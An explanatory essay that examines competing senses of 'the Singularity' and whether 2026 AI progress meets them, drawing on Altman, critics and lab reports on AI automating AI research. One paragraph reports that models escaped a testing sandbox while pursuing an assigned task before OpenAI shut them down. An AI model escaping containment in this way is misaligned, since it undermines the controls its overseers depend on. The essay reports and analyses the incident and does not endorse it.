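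They also reject the idea that machines could "surpass" us, arguing that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. AI already does far better than people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. That is a problem for the claim that a machine is twice as intelligent as a human, but not for the usual definition of superintelligence, which compares machines with the best people field by field. This comparison needs no overall score, just as one decathlete can beat another in all ten events even if nobody agrees on how to add up the points.

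Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, had a different test. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping from a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software, would be only part of the singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The models had been trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

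Jackson was right about the incident, but he was looking for independence, which is not one of the usual senses of "Singularity". Independence is closer to Roden's definition of a posthuman or to Vinge's Post-Human era. An intelligence explosion doesn't require it, since an obedient AI could design a long series of better AIs at its owners' request.

In Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*, the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that AI has reached the singularity "by the definition I'm familiar with", which depends on both how capable AI is and how fast it is advancing.

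In *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, Hoque agrees that a feedback loop is beginning to form, but objects that it is "built, directed, and gated by human beings". He thinks Altman may be right about where AI is heading but is wrong about the present. He also notes that Altman's company sells access to the singularity he is declaring. That doesn't make Altman wrong, but it is a good reason to want evidence beyond his word.

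### How far has self-improvement gone?

AI now does a substantial part of AI research. Even Riemer and Peter accept that models generate training data, tune prompts, and write and run code that improves the software around them. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic's Claude models were helping to build more powerful AI, and that the company thought the models could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. OpenAI's Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so models could also produce the kind of original results research needs. METR's October assessment of Anthropic also suggests that AI was speeding up progress there.

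Companies have been organising themselves around using AI to improve AI. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI. These moves show that well-informed people expect AI to take over its own improvement, but they are not evidence that it has done so.

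People still made the main decisions in August. They chose the research goals, checked the results, and oversaw the computing systems that train leading models. In December they were still deciding whether to hand over more of this work and debating rules for it, which would be unnecessary if the process were already outside human control. The podcast's hosts asked Altman about a proposal to require companies to release a model to the public before using it for further AI research. He said he wasn't sure about the method and thought shared limits on self-improvement were more important.

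People may keep a task because AI can't do it or because they don't want AI to do it. The first obstacle disappears as models improve, while the second lasts as long as people maintain it. Neither has to slow progress to an ordinary speed. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks implies that if people kept a tenth of the work, progress could still be ten times as fast, which is enough for the "decade's worth of research in a year" that Altman imagined in his 2025 essay. He also imagined a decade's worth in a month, which is 120 times as fast and would require people to keep less than 1 per cent of the work. People could therefore truthfully say that they are still in charge of the loop even when it goes much faster than they can comfortably follow.

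### Which senses does the evidence support?

The evidence is strongest for accelerating change, at least in AI itself. AI is helping people make better AI, and progress has sped up, so Altman's July statement is true if this is all it means.

AI research has sped up, but people still direct it. This speed-up is not enough to count as an intelligence explosion, though it could be the start of one, or it could fade. If recursive self-improvement means that AI builds its successors with little or no human direction, it has not begun.

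Superintelligence hasn't arrived either, although Musk says it has. AI has surpassed the best people in some kinds of mathematics and a growing number of other fields, but superintelligence would have to surpass them in practically every field. Altman himself was unsure in December how quickly AI could advance biology, where researchers have to wait for experiments and often have little data.

The world outside the laboratories has not changed abruptly. Even if an intelligence explosion happens inside them, Axios suggests, its effects outside would probably be delayed, because companies have to redesign their work and people have to decide when to trust the systems. This is close to More's 1998 argument for a surge instead of a singularity.

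Predictions of AI progress have had mixed success. Altman said in December that hardly any expert in AI or mathematics had expected, at the start of 2026, how much models would be able to do in mathematics by the end of the year. But in 2025 he had correctly forecast that systems would find novel insights the following year. Neither case properly tests the event horizon thesis, because it applies only once minds greater than ours exist.

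Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines is the furthest from happening. Quiggin uses "Singularity" in roughly this sense, for an almost instantaneous change in what it means to be human, caused by AI and biotechnology together. Nothing that Altman, Musk or Hassabis pointed to in 2026 was a change of that kind.

### Taking the word out of the argument

One way to find out whether people disagree about facts is to ask them questions that don't contain the disputed word. The table applies such questions to Altman and two of the replies to him, then adds a question that contains the word.

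| Question | Altman | Riemer and Peter | Hoque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI help to make better AI? | Yes | Yes, it improves some components | Yes, a feedback loop is beginning to form |
| Does it do so without human direction? | Not yet | No | No |
| Has it surpassed people? | In many ways | At some tasks, but there is no overall ranking | In some narrow but increasingly important fields |
| Are we in the Singularity? | Yes in July, nearly in December | No | No |

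The answers to the first three questions are so similar that the disagreement over the fourth must be mostly about words. Altman calls the early part of the process the Singularity, while his critics use the term for a later part or for the result.

Musk's dispute with Riemer and Peter is more substantial. If superintelligence has unequivocally arrived, the best AI should be able to do almost any intellectual task that a child can. Riemer and Peter say there are still some it can't do. Someone could settle this by testing the models on a list of tasks, without mentioning the Singularity.

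Anthropic and Quiggin also disagree about what will happen in AI laboratories over the next few years, and they would still disagree if they defined "Singularity" the same way. Anthropic thinks AI could soon automate nearly all of AI research. Quiggin subtitled his October post "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", alluding to the old joke that fusion is always twenty years away.
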